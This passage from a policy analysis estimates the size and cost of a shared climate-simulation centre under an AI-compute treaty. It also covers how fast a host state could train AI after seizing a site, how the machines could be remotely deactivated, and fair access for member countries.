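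Sharing can't replace every repeated calculation. Physicists need independent results from different versions of the lattice equations to check that an answer doesn't depend on the method. A new question may also require configurations that nobody has produced.

Climate output is much harder to move. A kilometre-scale programme that simulated 540 years and saved 20 surface quantities every hour, at two bytes per value, would produce about 64 petabytes. That is 650 times as much as the lattice collection and would take 1.6 years to send at 10 Gbit/s (own arithmetic). Climate scientists would have to analyse most of it at the centre.

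### How large would a climate centre have to be?

Those 540 years could come from three modelling groups that each simulate two warming scenarios three times, for 30 years per run. Three models are useful for the same reason as independent lattice calculations. If the centre repeats a programme of this size every year, the number of simulations it must run at once is

$$G = \frac{Y}{a\,v}$$

where $Y$ is the number of simulated years needed per year, $a$ the share of time the machine is available, and $v$ the model's speed in simulated days per day. The table assumes 80 percent availability and that all three models match ICON's measured speeds at 1.25 km on JUPITER. It rounds $G$ up to whole groups of chips (own arithmetic).

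| Superchips per simulation | Simulated days per day | Time for a 30-year run | Simulations at once | Superchips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 33 | 14 months | 21 | 43,000 |
| 4,096 | 60 | 7.5 months | 12 | 49,000 |
| 20,480 | 146 | 3 months | 5 | 102,000 |

The middle option is probably the best compromise. It needs about twice as many chips as JUPITER has. At the H100 price above, the accelerators alone would cost about $1.5 billion. Slower models, failed runs and other sciences would require more.

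Using newer chips would make the centre smaller but no safer. If climate models speed up in proportion to memory bandwidth, about 8,000 Rubin chips could do the same work as the 49,000 older chips. At 8-bit precision, the Rubin chips would also train AI roughly 50 percent faster (own arithmetic).

### Seizure and unequal access

The twelve simulations don't need to exchange data, so they can run in different buildings or countries. The next table shows how long a host government would take to complete a training run after seizing one site. It assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, at 16-bit precision for ordinary chips, and that the government has no other chips (own arithmetic).

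| Arrangement | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One site, ordinary chips | 14 hours | 2 months |
| Twelve sites, ordinary chips | 7 days | 23 months |
| One site, simulation-only chips | 9 days | 2.4 years |
| Twelve sites, simulation-only chips | 3.5 months | 29 years |

Splitting the centre would require more staff, buildings and inspectors, but it would barely slow the simulations. Several hosts acting together could still combine their sites, and a host with a large store of undeclared chips would gain less from seizing a site.

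Legal immunity would not stop a host country determined to seize the centre, so other countries would want a way to disable the machine. The MIRI draft allows for remote deactivation, but the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block the order after seizing a centre on its own territory. Licences that expire unless the treaty body renews them would avoid a shutdown vote, but the body would have to be able to withhold renewal without the host's consent.

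Politics would still affect who gets access. A declassified document published by the CIA records American proposals to bar nationals of Communist countries from university supercomputers, or to give them only supervised access. The standard US safeguard plan also required special permission for citizens of Iran, Cuba and several other countries. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

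If shared centres became the only legal place to run large simulations, a country that lost access would lose that kind of research entirely. A treaty could guarantee every member a minimum share of computing time and let scientists appeal against refusals. Without this guarantee, excluded countries would have the same reason India had to build their own machines.
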